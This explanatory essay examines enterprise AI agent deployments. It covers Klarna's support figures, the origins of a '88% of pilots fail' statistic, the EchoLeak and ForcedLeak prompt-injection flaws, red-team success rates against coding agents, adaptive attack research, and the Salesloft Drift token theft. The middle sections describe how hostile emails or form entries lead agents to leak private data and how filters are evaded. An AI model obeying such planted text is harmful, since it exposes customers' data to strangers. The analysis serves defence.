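In May 2025, Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been too dominant a factor in the company's decisions. CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* quotes him as saying that this can lead to "lower quality" and that customers should always be able to reach a human. Fortune (2025) reported that the new scheme began with two freelancers and a pilot in which workers would choose their own hours. Klarna hoped the scheme would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced workers.

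The assistant stayed in service and still handled two-thirds of enquiries, although many readers took the hiring as a retreat from AI. Klarna told the financial news site Finextra that it was "evolving" its strategy. heise online's *After AI offensive* reports that Siemiatkowski did not consider the hiring a major change and still expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. The company planned to use people for premium service and leave the easy questions to AI.

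Klarna kept its assistant and added people to work alongside it, citing quality of service rather than a governance failure, so its case isn't a rollback in Sinch's sense. But it raises the question of why Klarna was worried about quality when the assistant's figures were so good.

An average can improve while the hardest cases get worse. Klarna reported that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since it launched its assistant. Suppose a company receives 10,000 enquiries, of which 9,000 are simple and 1,000 are hard, such as disputed payments. Before the company introduces an assistant, 1,700 simple enquiries and 300 hard ones lead to a second contact. Afterwards, 1,000 simple enquiries and 500 hard ones do. The total has fallen by 25%, from 2,000 to 1,500, but the share of hard enquiries that lead to a second contact has risen from 30% to 50%.

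Average resolution times can also mislead. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried Klarna's assistant in 2024, told his followers that it recited documents and quickly passed him on to human support. He called it a filter, though he praised it for not making things up. If a company counts only the chats its assistant finishes, sending hard cases to people will shorten the assistant's average time. That average leaves out the customers with hard cases, who may wait longer than before.

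The public record doesn't show that either of these things happened at Klarna. The company's figures are totals and averages for all enquiries, with no separate results for hard ones. Siemiatkowski commented on quality without identifying any type of enquiry that had gone badly, and Orosz's test was one person's experience. Klarna may have had a problem with disputed payments, or it may have concluded that some customers prefer to talk to a person even when the assistant gives the right answer.

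The furniture shop could use its own records to report repeat contacts separately for refunds, damaged goods and forwarded email threads. It could also follow each customer until the problem was solved, including any time spent with a human. It would need enough cases in each group, because a pilot with no failures in 20 damaged-goods emails would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%.

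### Where the 88% figure comes from

According to another popular statistic, 88% of enterprise agents never reach production, but articles credit the number to different sources. *Schrödinger's AI Agent*, a newsletter article by Mullapudi, credits research by Forrester and the software company Anaconda, and also mentions a survey of 650 technology leaders. *88% of AI Agent Pilots Never Reach Production*, by wowhow, names Anaconda and Forrester Consulting too. Velocity Software Solutions' *Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) credits a report by Dynatrace, a monitoring company. The marketing firm Digital Applied supports the number with different figures, 85% from Gartner and more than 80% from McKinsey.

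Independent surveys would be unlikely to match so exactly, especially when companies define agents and production differently. The earliest version backed by counts comes from IDC, a market research firm, and it wasn't about agents. IDC's *EMEA Leaders in the Age of AI Everywhere* describes an April 2024 survey of 220 respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. On average, their organizations had run 40 generative AI proofs of concept in the previous 12 months, leading to five production launches. A proof of concept is a small trial of whether an idea can work, often run before a pilot with real users.

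The computer maker Lenovo then published regional results from the same IDC survey. Lenovo's *CIO Playbook 2025* (2025) reports that five of 41 proofs of concept in Europe and the Middle East had launched, so 88% had not. For Asia and the Pacific, Lenovo reports that three of 23 had launched, leaving 87% that had not. *Why 88 to 95 Percent of Enterprise AI Pilots Never Reach Production* (Wondrasek, 2026) gives a global figure of four launches from 33 proofs of concept, or 88% not launched. Lenovo describes these as AI projects in general, while IDC's own publication specifies generative AI.

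The number's meaning changed as other writers repeated it. In an April 2025 interview, a Lenovo executive said that 12% of AI proofs of concept made it to production. CIO&Leader headlined the interview *88% of AI projects never leave the lab*. By 2026, many articles had replaced "projects" with "agents", although the survey took place before most companies were trying agents.

The word "never" was wrong because the survey couldn't follow the trials to their end. IDC's *Time to Make the AI Pivot* (2024) was more careful, reporting that a typical company had put fewer than six into production "so far". When companies are quickly starting more trials, the share launched so far can be much lower than the share that eventually launches. Suppose half of all trials reach production after a year, and a company that started ten last year starts 40 this year. It will launch five this year, all from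 last year's group. Dividing those five by this year's 40 trials gives a rate of 12.5%, even though half of the company's trials eventually reach production.

Later figures from the same partnership are much higher. For the 2026 edition of its playbook, Lenovo reported that 46% of AI proofs of concept had already reached production. IDC's research director for AI in Europe told ITdaily, in *From test to production and a love of hybrid*, that the share had risen from barely 10% in the previous year's research to almost half in 2025. Changes in the samples or questions may explain some of the increase. Even so, anyone who still cites the 88% is using a figure that its source has replaced, and applying it to a technology that the survey did not measure.

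HyperSense Software, a development company, once wrote about what "the successful 12%" of agent projects did differently, citing the think tank RAND, Gartner and the consulting firm Deloitte. In the current version, *AI Agents in Production* (2026), the company no longer gives a single figure and explains that the share of successful projects depends on the source.

A related claim, that only 5% of companies reach production, has a similar history. Cleanlab cites MIT research that found 95% of organizations struggling to get meaningful value from AI, then refers in the next sentence to "the 5% that reach production". A company can have an agent in production and get little value from it, so the MIT finding doesn't show that only 5% reach production.

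Even an accurate launch rate would be a poor measure of whether pilots work as tests. A company may stop a trial because the budget ran out, or because the agent kept sending refunds to the wrong people. In the second case the pilot worked as a test, and counting it as a failure would give companies a reason to release agents they should stop.

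## Outside text that agents obey: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce

Prompt injection could have caused some of the data exposures in Sinch's survey. In 2025, security researchers showed that it worked against two widely sold business products, and both vendors fixed the flaws before the researchers published them.

### Two flaws that researchers found first

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. It answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they have access to. In January 2025, the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click anything. The leak would happen later, when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question and it retrieved the outsider's email along with the company's own documents.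 Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

Aim's researchers had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found related problems in May. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

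EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. According to its record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both scores reflect an attack that needs no password or action by the victim and can expose a lot of confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also counted effects beyond Copilot and a small risk of altered data.

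Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" in the same record. Customers would have found this hard to check themselves, because the attack could hide which email caused the leak.

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's sales and customer records. Many companies have a website form where potential customers leave their details and a message, which Salesforce stores as a new record. Noma Security, another startup, found that a stranger could put instructions for the agent in this form. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent could follow those instructions and send out data about other sales contacts.

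Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later and introduced its main fix on 8 September, according to Martin (2025) in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*. Noma published its findings on 25 September. The severity score was 9.4, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesforce's fix stops agents from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list. The company also took back control of an address it had trusted but allowed to expire.

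Neither Martin nor The Hacker News reports that any customer lost data through ForcedLeak. However, Salesforce's statement to Martin doesn't rule it out, and Noma advised customers to search their existing enquiries for suspicious entries.

Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman in June that Agentforce might have a weakness like Copilot's, about seven weeks before Noma reported one. Similar flaws have kept appearing since. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another Agentforce flaw, which could be exploited through a public form, and a Copilot flaw that could be exploited through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft patched the SharePoint flaw in January 2026, but the news site Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully stop data from getting out. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft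 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes another flaw, which Microsoft has fixed and which has no known victims. The patches closed particular routes, but the agents could still treat a stranger's text as instructions.

### The three conditions for data theft

On the day Aim published EchoLeak, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had already seen attacks of this kind on a dozen products. He calls the combination behind them the "lethal trifecta": an agent reads text an attacker could have written, has access to private data, and can send data out. The furniture shop's support agent meets all three conditions.

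| Condition | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Agentforce | Furniture shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' text | Emails from outside the company | Messages from a public web form | Customers' emails |
| Can reach private data | An employee's emails and files | Records of sales contacts | Orders and home addresses |
| Can send data out | Outside web addresses in its answers | Outside web addresses in its answers | Replies to customers |

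An outsider can't use the agent to steal data if any one of these is missing. A chatbot that reads strangers' emails but can't access private records has nothing to leak. An agent that searches salary records is safe from outsiders if it reads only what the personnel department writes, though a dishonest employee could still attack it.

The conditions apply only to data theft. An agent that can't send anything out could still obey a hostile email and delete an order. The shop's agent could refund a purchase that a stranger made up, without revealing anyone's address. To cause this kind of damage, an attacker needs only an agent that reads the attacker's text and has permission to do something harmful.

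Gruss told Goldman the basic flaw was that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", so Copilot could treat a sentence in a stranger's email as a command.

### What a mailbox or public form changes

A pilot can use the same model, private records and reply function as production and still lack text from strangers. The team picks the documents and often writes the test emails itself. In simplified form, the number of leaks is

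leaks a day = hostile messages a day × share the agent obeys × share of those in which data gets out.

The furniture shop's pilot had no hostile messages, so its 500 clean tasks give no information about how often the agent would obey one.

Suppose it obeys 1% of them, and data gets out every time. If the public inbox receives five hostile emails a day, the shop can expect a leak about every 20 days. If someone sends 200 differently worded emails in one afternoon, and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one leak is

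1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

The model is no worse than it was in the pilot, but strangers can now write to it.

A team can easily overlook outside text entering the data its agent reads. A company using Agentforce might have described its agent as working only with internal sales records, but strangers could add text to those records through a public form, and it stayed there until an employee asked the agent about them. The furniture shop's order database also has fields that can contain outsiders' text, such as delivery notes, product reviews and reasons for returns. The team should ask who could have written each field the agent reads, because storing text in an internal database doesn't make it trustworthy.

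A pilot that uses real mailboxes can still miss attacks sent by email. If 50 employees try Copilot on their own inboxes for two weeks, it will read plenty of outside email, but an attacker has little reason to target those 50 people. The employees' own questions wouldn't have exposed EchoLeak either, because the questions weren't the source of the problem. Specialists needed months of deliberate work to find it.

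When a company connects an agent to a new mailbox or form, it should run attack tests as it would for a new release, even if nobody has changed the model. In the industry briefing described by Help Net Security, 53% of companies had agents or assistants that retrieve documents, and each such system adds places where hostile text can enter. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager company 1Password, recommends running a set of attacks automatically whenever a team changes an agent's model, instructions or configuration. People then investigate only the results that differ from the previous run.

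### How often current models obey

Attack tests estimate the share of hostile messages that an agent obeys, which is very small for some of the newest models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes results from Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned to test coding agents available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and tried each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft or financial fraud.

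In Claude Code's auto mode, automated checks replace most requests for a person's approval. They look for suspicious instructions in the text the agent retrieves and compare its actions with the user's request. Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in a mode with automated review and in one with full access.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
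| Latest Claude models without auto mode's checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83%, or 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03%, or 137 of 720 |

OpenAI's automated review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The results show much less about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% would be two successes out of 2,160, and a drop from two to zero could easily be due to chance.

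Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' own browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Other tests from 2026 found higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents from several model families, and an automated judge found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended with a compromised agent. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on synthetic business documents containing hidden instructions. Three small open models obeyed between 84% and 90% of the instructions, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, obeyed 56%. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed 10.7% on average, but 2% when the instructions were meant to steal data.

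Sonnet 5 scored 0% in Trajectory Labs' test and 10.7% in another. The tests used different tasks, attacks and definitions of success, and auto mode is a feature of Claude Code, not of the model. A company that buys Sonnet 5 for its own support agent can't assume that either number applies to that agent.

Human attackers have had some success too, in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user an answer with no sign of it, so an employee who read only that answer could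 easily have missed the attack.

Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They could see the conversation before the point where they inserted their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, while someone writing to the furniture shop could study the agent's reply and write again.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can rule out

By the rule of three, 720 independent attempts without a success put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 3/720, or about 0.4% per attempt. But Trajectory Labs repeated each scenario ten times, and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If the ten attempts at each scenario always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%.

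The truth probably lies between these extremes. Kaur's correction for similar tasks divides the 720 attempts by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario.

| Correlation within a scenario | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound | Successes per 1,000 attacks at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 23 |
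| 1 | 72 | 4.2% | 42 |

The correlation can't be estimated from zero successes, but the results for GPT-5.6 Sol could give a rough idea of it. The correlation would be high if the 42 successes in Auto-review mode came from five scenarios that worked nearly every time, and close to zero if they came from 40 different scenarios. It might be different for Claude.

Testing more scenarios would improve the bound far more reliably than repeating the same ones. With 720 different scenarios tried once each, the bound would be 0.4% without any assumption about repeated attempts, as long as the scenarios were not close copies of one another.

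Even if the true rate were at the lowest bound, 0.4%, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages would have a 98% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent. That failure rate might be acceptable when each failure is a wrong refund, but not when a single failure can leak the whole customer database.

### Why attackers who adapt weaken the bound

All these bounds assume that future attacks resemble a random sample of the attacks in the test, but a real attacker can keep rewording a message until it works.

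Suppose one wording in 10,000 defeats the shop's agent every time, and the rest never do. A test with 720 randomly chosen wordings has a 7% chance of including one that works. An attacker who can practise on a similar agent and tries 10,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one. The attacker can then send it to the shop and succeed on the first try, even though the average success rate over all wordings is 0.01%, well below the bound from the test.

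Trajectory Labs' test did include some adaptation, because its attacks were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that is not in the published results. They were not tuned against the newer Claude models in auto mode or against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the zero measures how well those models resist attacks designed for another model.

Prompt injection attacks can succeed far more often when attackers tune their messages to the target. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Nasr and colleagues on twelve published defences that had let through almost no attacks prepared in advance. Attackers that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump on two GPT-5.6 models. Older automated methods scored 0%, while a better-trained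 attacker succeeded within ten tries in 45% of cases on one model and 94% on the other.

The Gray Swan results also give little sign that attackers run out of ideas. Throughout the competition, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Some participants probably reused methods that had worked elsewhere, but real attackers can do that too.

By autumn 2026, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built an automated attacker in which many AI agents share notes as they search for a message that works. It could reliably make models follow outside instructions, including models that had looked robust on public tests. The target models resisted less well as the attacking model became more capable.

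These experiments probably overstate the risk of data theft from a finished product. The researchers switched off Gemini's safeguards that operate outside the model, and they asked for harmless actions, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. A model might carry out a harmless request from a stranger but refuse to send out customers' addresses. The researchers chose harmless actions to separate a model's ability to ignore outside instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous. They also point out that several harmless steps can combine to cause harm.

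If an agent's resistance to attack depends on the attacker's ability, a test result can go out of date even if the agent, its permissions and its ordinary users stay the same. The furniture shop could pass a good attack test in January and be vulnerable in June because a better attacking model had come out. It would need to repeat the test with newer attackers as well as after its own changes.

On 8 August, the day after Anthropic published the zero result, Willison (2026) wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026) described it as a failure of auto mode but then accepted a reader's objection that it wasn't a classic prompt injection. Claude had run ordinary-looking code in an environment that the attacker had prepared, rather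 than obeying a hidden instruction. The attack therefore doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but it shows that an agent can do well on a prompt injection test and still run an attacker's program.

A more informative pilot test would let skilled testers see the agent's responses and keep changing their messages, and would record how many attempts they needed for their first success. If they fail after 2,000 attempts, the shop knows roughly how much effort an attacker of similar skill would need, but it still has no upper bound on a more skilled attacker's success rate.

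### Defences and what they cost

Choosing a more resistant model is the easiest improvement, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* shows how large the gap can be between small open models and Claude Sonnet 5. But a support agent can't ignore every request in an outside email. When a customer writes "please deliver the table to my sister's house instead," the shop wants the agent to follow that instruction, even though it comes from untrusted text. The model has to distinguish it from a request that would send a paid-for table to a thief. Training the model to be more suspicious may prevent some thefts, but it may also frustrate honest customers who have moved.

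Filters look for hostile instructions before the model acts on them. Microsoft had such a filter in Copilot, but the EchoLeak attack got past it. Anthropic's auto mode checks both the incoming text and the agent's actions, but it also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's action classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed those attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the share it would miss in ordinary use.

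Filters also stop legitimate work. If a filter at the furniture shop wrongly held back 1% of emails, about 100 customers a day would wait for a person. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action, though many of those blocks may have been correct. A block can also make an attack worse. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

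A company can also design the agent so that one of the three conditions for data theft is missing. This limits what an attacker can steal even if the model obeys a hostile message.

One defence is to keep strangers' text away from the agent. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added ways to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. An employee who turned on such a restriction would be safer but might get an answer that ignored a supplier's latest price. The furniture shop can't use this defence because its agent's job is to read customers' emails.

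Another approach is to block the routes by which data can leave, as Salesforce did with its list of trusted addresses. Agents then can't use other web addresses, even useful ones, until someone approves them, and someone has to keep the list up to date. In both EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the data could have left through an address that the vendor already trusted. Salesforce later made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions, Claw Times reports, but this works only if the people confirming them pay attention. At the furniture shop, the agent's reply could carry data out, since the attacker may be the person it is answering.

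The remaining option is to limit the agent's access to private data. Under least privilege, the agent would have access only to the orders of the customer whose email it is handling. Because senders can forge email addresses, the shop would first have to verify the customer, for example through a login. The database has to enforce this limit, because an attacker could try to override a limit written in the agent's instructions. The agent would become less useful to someone asking about a gift that a friend had ordered, and a human would have to handle that request.

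Some designs separate reading from acting. Kurakin and colleagues list CaMeL and FIDES among the systems that apply established security principles to the whole agent. In a simple version for the furniture shop, a model with no access to tools would read the email and fill in a form with an order number, a request type and an amount. A separate program would act on the form without seeing the email. Free-form instructions could not reach that program, but a hostile email could still produce a false order number, so the program would have to check that the order belonged to the sender. A customer who wrote about a broken chair leg, a missing cushion and a complaint about the driver would have to wait for a person, because the request would not fit the form.

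The shop can test a limit on access more conclusively than a model's resistance to malicious instructions. During the pilot, an engineer can use the agent's production credentials to request another customer's order and check that the database refuses. If the database applies the rule correctly to every request, the protection doesn't depend on how an email is worded or which model reads it. The test result no longer holds if someone widens the agent's permissions, and an attacker who steals a token with broader access can bypass the agent.

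## Access tokens that pile up: the Drift chat agent breach

An attacker who steals an agent's access token doesn't have to fool the agent. Companies use Drift, a chat agent owned by Salesloft, to talk to potential customers on their websites. In August 2025, someone stole Drift's access tokens and used them to copy those companies' records from Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

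### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

The break-in began months before the thefts. SecurityWeek reports that between March and June 2025 the attacker got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and downloaded material from it. The attacker later entered Drift's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, and took the tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) says Salesloft kept some of the secrets for its AWS systems on GitHub, so losing the first account put the second at risk. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft's September statement about the breach did not explain how the attacker entered either account, or why the company stored the tokens in that cloud environment.

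Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work for Google's threat intelligence group and its incident response firm, Mandiant, describe the attack in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce accounts, first counting the records of users, customers, sales and support cases and then exporting large numbers of them. The attacker then searched the stolen text for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data storage service Snowflake, so a token that opened only Salesforce could give the attacker access to other systems.

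Attackers can find credentials in support cases, because people paste keys and logs into them when they ask for help. The attacker copied the text of such cases from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* reports that the text contained 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own services. Cloudflare replaced all of them and found no suspicious activity involving them, but it still expected the attacker to use the stolen information against customers of the affected companies.

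The figure of 700 is the number of organizations potentially affected, not the number of confirmed thefts. How much each organization lost depended on what it had connected to Drift and what its employees and customers had typed into Salesforce.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Cloudflare didn't learn that it was affected until three days later. Salesloft had at first indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on 28 August, Google reported that on 9 August the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Each system revokes only its own tokens, so revoking the Salesforce tokens had not ended Drift's access to email. Google revoked the email tokens and advised customers to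 treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

### How one approval keeps working

To connect Drift to Salesforce, a customer's administrator logs in to Salesforce once, reviews what Drift is asking to do, and approves it. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token and a refresh token under a standard called OAuth. Drift sends the access token with each request, so Salesforce doesn't require a password or a code from the administrator's phone. When the access token expires, Drift uses the refresh token to get a new one. The connection can therefore keep working after the administrator has forgotten about it or left the company.

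In this basic arrangement, anyone who has the tokens can use them. Drift may need them at three in the morning, when a visitor starts a chat, and can't wait for the customer to log in, so it stores them itself, along with those of every other customer. SpecterOps points out that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app in Salesforce, although the security of their records now also depended on Salesloft's cloud account.

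### Why one customer's pilot can't show the danger

Suppose any store of tokens has a 2% chance each year of losing its contents to a thief. A vendor with 700 customers could keep their tokens in 700 separate stores, each with an independent risk, or put them all in one.

| | 700 separate stores | One shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of customers affected a year | 14 | 14 |
| Chance of a year with no thefts | Less than one in a million | 98% |
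| Chance of losing all 700 customers' tokens in a year | Practically zero | 2% |
| Chance that one customer's year-long pilot sees no theft | 98% | 98% |

The average loss is the same, but the shared store produces long periods without a breach and an occasional disaster. A single customer would have the same clean record with or without the shared store. The pilot would also last weeks, not a year, and its token might give access only to test data.

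Adding customers barely improves the evidence if they share a store. By the rule of three, 700 independent customers with a clean year would put the upper bound on the yearly risk at about 0.4%. But with one store, either all of them are exposed or none are. Kaur's correction for similar trials, with a group of 700 and a correlation of 1, reduces the sample to

700 / (1 + 699 × 1) = 1.

The vendor has observed only one token store for one year. The store's risk will also probably rise above 2% as more customers connect, because a thief has more reason to spend months attacking a store that holds 700 companies' tokens than one that holds a single trial customer's.

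If the furniture shop rented its support agent from a vendor, the pilot transcripts wouldn't show where the vendor kept the shop's token. The shop's employees would have to ask who at the vendor could read the token, whether other customers' tokens were stored with it, and which other accounts could be used to reach it. At Salesloft, those accounts included one on GitHub.

### What was specific to an AI agent

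This was mostly an ordinary supply-chain breach, in which an attacker reaches many companies through one supplier. No model misbehaved, and the attacker didn't use prompt injection. Salesloft told customers that the campaign didn't result from a weakness in Drift. A simple program for booking sales meetings, with the same tokens in the same cloud account, would have exposed the same records. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline. The tokens did belong to that agent, but a better language model would not have protected them.

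Agents do give companies a reason to create more of these tokens, with broader access. To move a delivery, the furniture shop's agent would need access to the order database and the warehouse system, and a way to email the customer, at any hour. The Record describes Drift as a tool that companies typically integrate with other systems to track their contact with customers. Drift is useful because of these connections, which also make its tokens valuable to attackers.

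It is also harder to decide how little access an agent needs than to decide this for an ordinary automated account. Auth0, a login software company owned by Okta, argues that an ordinary account is safe partly because the code using it is fixed. An engineer can read that code, see which records it requests and grant access only to those. An agent chooses its next step based on what a customer writes, so a team that can't predict which records it will need may grant access to all of them. Anyone who steals the agent's token can then use everything it opens, and so can the agent if it makes a mistake or finds a token meant for something else.

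### What Okta's index measured

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, published its Enterprise AI Index in July 2026. The index measures which AI products companies adopted and how fast, based on four years of sign-on records from more than 20,000 organizations, covering 109 AI products. It contains no figure on how often agents use human employees' accounts, though several articles claim Okta has measured this.

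Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Still Logging In as Humans* nevertheless presents them as a finding of the index. AI Accelerator Institute goes further and writes that companies rely more on shared logins and fixed keys as they add AI platforms. The claim seems to rest on remarks by Fei Liu, a researcher at Okta. According to Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling agents' access, Liu named three common methods: service accounts (accounts made for programs), static API keys (fixed codes that typically don't expire) and, in some cases, shared human logins. This is an expert's description and not a count, though an Okta researcher may know a lot about customers' habits.

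Sign-on records would be a poor way to get that count, because an agent that logs in with an employee's password appears in them as the employee, and one that uses a static key may never pass through the sign-on page.

Shared logins are still a problem because when an agent takes over a person's login, the log records the agent's actions under that person's name. The log still shows what happened and when, so Liu's warning that the company completely loses its audit trail is a little too strong. But if the furniture shop's agent used an employee's account and sent a refund to a stranger, the shop might spend a day questioning the employee before anyone thought to look at the agent.

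The index does contain one relevant result. In June 2026, most of the companies it covered used more than one AI platform. If the furniture shop gave five vendors access to its customer records, and each vendor had the 2% yearly risk from the earlier example, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.10.

When Okta launched a sign-on product for agents in August 2026, it wrote that most agents reach company data through static keys, one-off OAuth approvals and custom connections. It also reported that only 34% of organizations apply the same security controls to agents as to human workers. Some of the remaining organizations could have stricter controls for agents, but most probably don't.

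Companies may be planning more than they did. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that barely half of organizations have a strategy for managing AI. A year earlier, 91% already used agents, but only 10% had a well-developed strategy for non-human identities, the accounts and keys that software uses. Okta calls the change significant progress, but a general AI strategy may not cover those accounts and keys. Okta's *Businesses at Work Report 2026* (2026) reports that 90% of companies still lack a clear plan to secure non-human identities. Okta sells products for all of these problems, and none of the figures measures how often weak controls led to a breach.

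### Short-lived tokens

Aona AI, another security vendor, describes static keys as long-lived and often copied into configuration files, where they are hard to track and revoke. Replacing them with tokens that expire after an hour would make most forgotten copies useless to a thief.

The Drift attacker could have stolen a lot of data even if access tokens had expired after an hour. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. At that speed, an attacker could take data from about 20 customers in an hour by working through them one at a time, and from far more by running many exports at once. A one-hour limit would have inconvenienced the attacker somewhat, because they had been active in Cloudflare's account the day before the export and would have needed a new token to return. But they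 had also stolen refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens, and a short lifetime helps only if the thief can't renew the token.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that the breach persisted because nobody rechecked Drift's authorization after the tokens were issued. One possible check is whether a request using the tokens comes from Drift's own servers. Larsen and colleagues list many addresses used in the attack that are on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The check should have blocked requests from those addresses, but it might not have stopped an attacker who could send requests from inside Drift's cloud account.

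### Separate identities

Drift already had its own identity in Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to examine the "Drift connection user" activity in their logs, which would have been much harder if Drift had logged in as a salesperson. The attacker deleted the export jobs, but the logs remained. Salesloft and Salesforce could also cancel Drift's access without locking out any employees.

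So a separate identity helped with the investigation and clean-up, but it didn't prevent the theft, because the stolen tokens carried that identity. It also helps only with agents the company knows about, since, as Aona AI points out, someone has to register an agent before the company can govern it.

### Access reviews

In an access review, someone goes through a list of permissions and removes those nobody needs. The best evidence for removing them comes from Sophos, a security firm, and its subsidiary Secureworks. Sophos (2025) reported that Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts. Sophos itself still used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which it said greatly reduced the risk to customer data. It replaced all its Drift-related credentials anyway. Sophos doesn't say whether a review led to either decision,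 so the example supports having fewer connections more than it supports any particular method of reducing them.

Reviews also leave unneeded access in place until the next review. The Cloud Security Alliance cites an estimate by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed. Even if reviews every 90 days caught every unneeded permission, each permission would last another 45 days on average, assuming permissions became unnecessary at random times. Monthly reviews would cut that to about 15 days, and a token that expired when its task ended would stay active for almost no time after it was needed. But a website chat agent's work has no set end, and a reviewer in July 2025 would probably have kept Drift's access to Salesforce because the sales team was using it.

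IBM's *The accountability gap in autonomous AI* adds that periodic reviews assume a company can plan access in advance, which is difficult when an agent's work varies. Companies are still doing many more of them. Okta's *Businesses at Work* report finds that access reviews on its platform rose more than ninefold in two years. A review counts toward that total even if the reviewer approves every line, so the number of permissions removed would be more informative.

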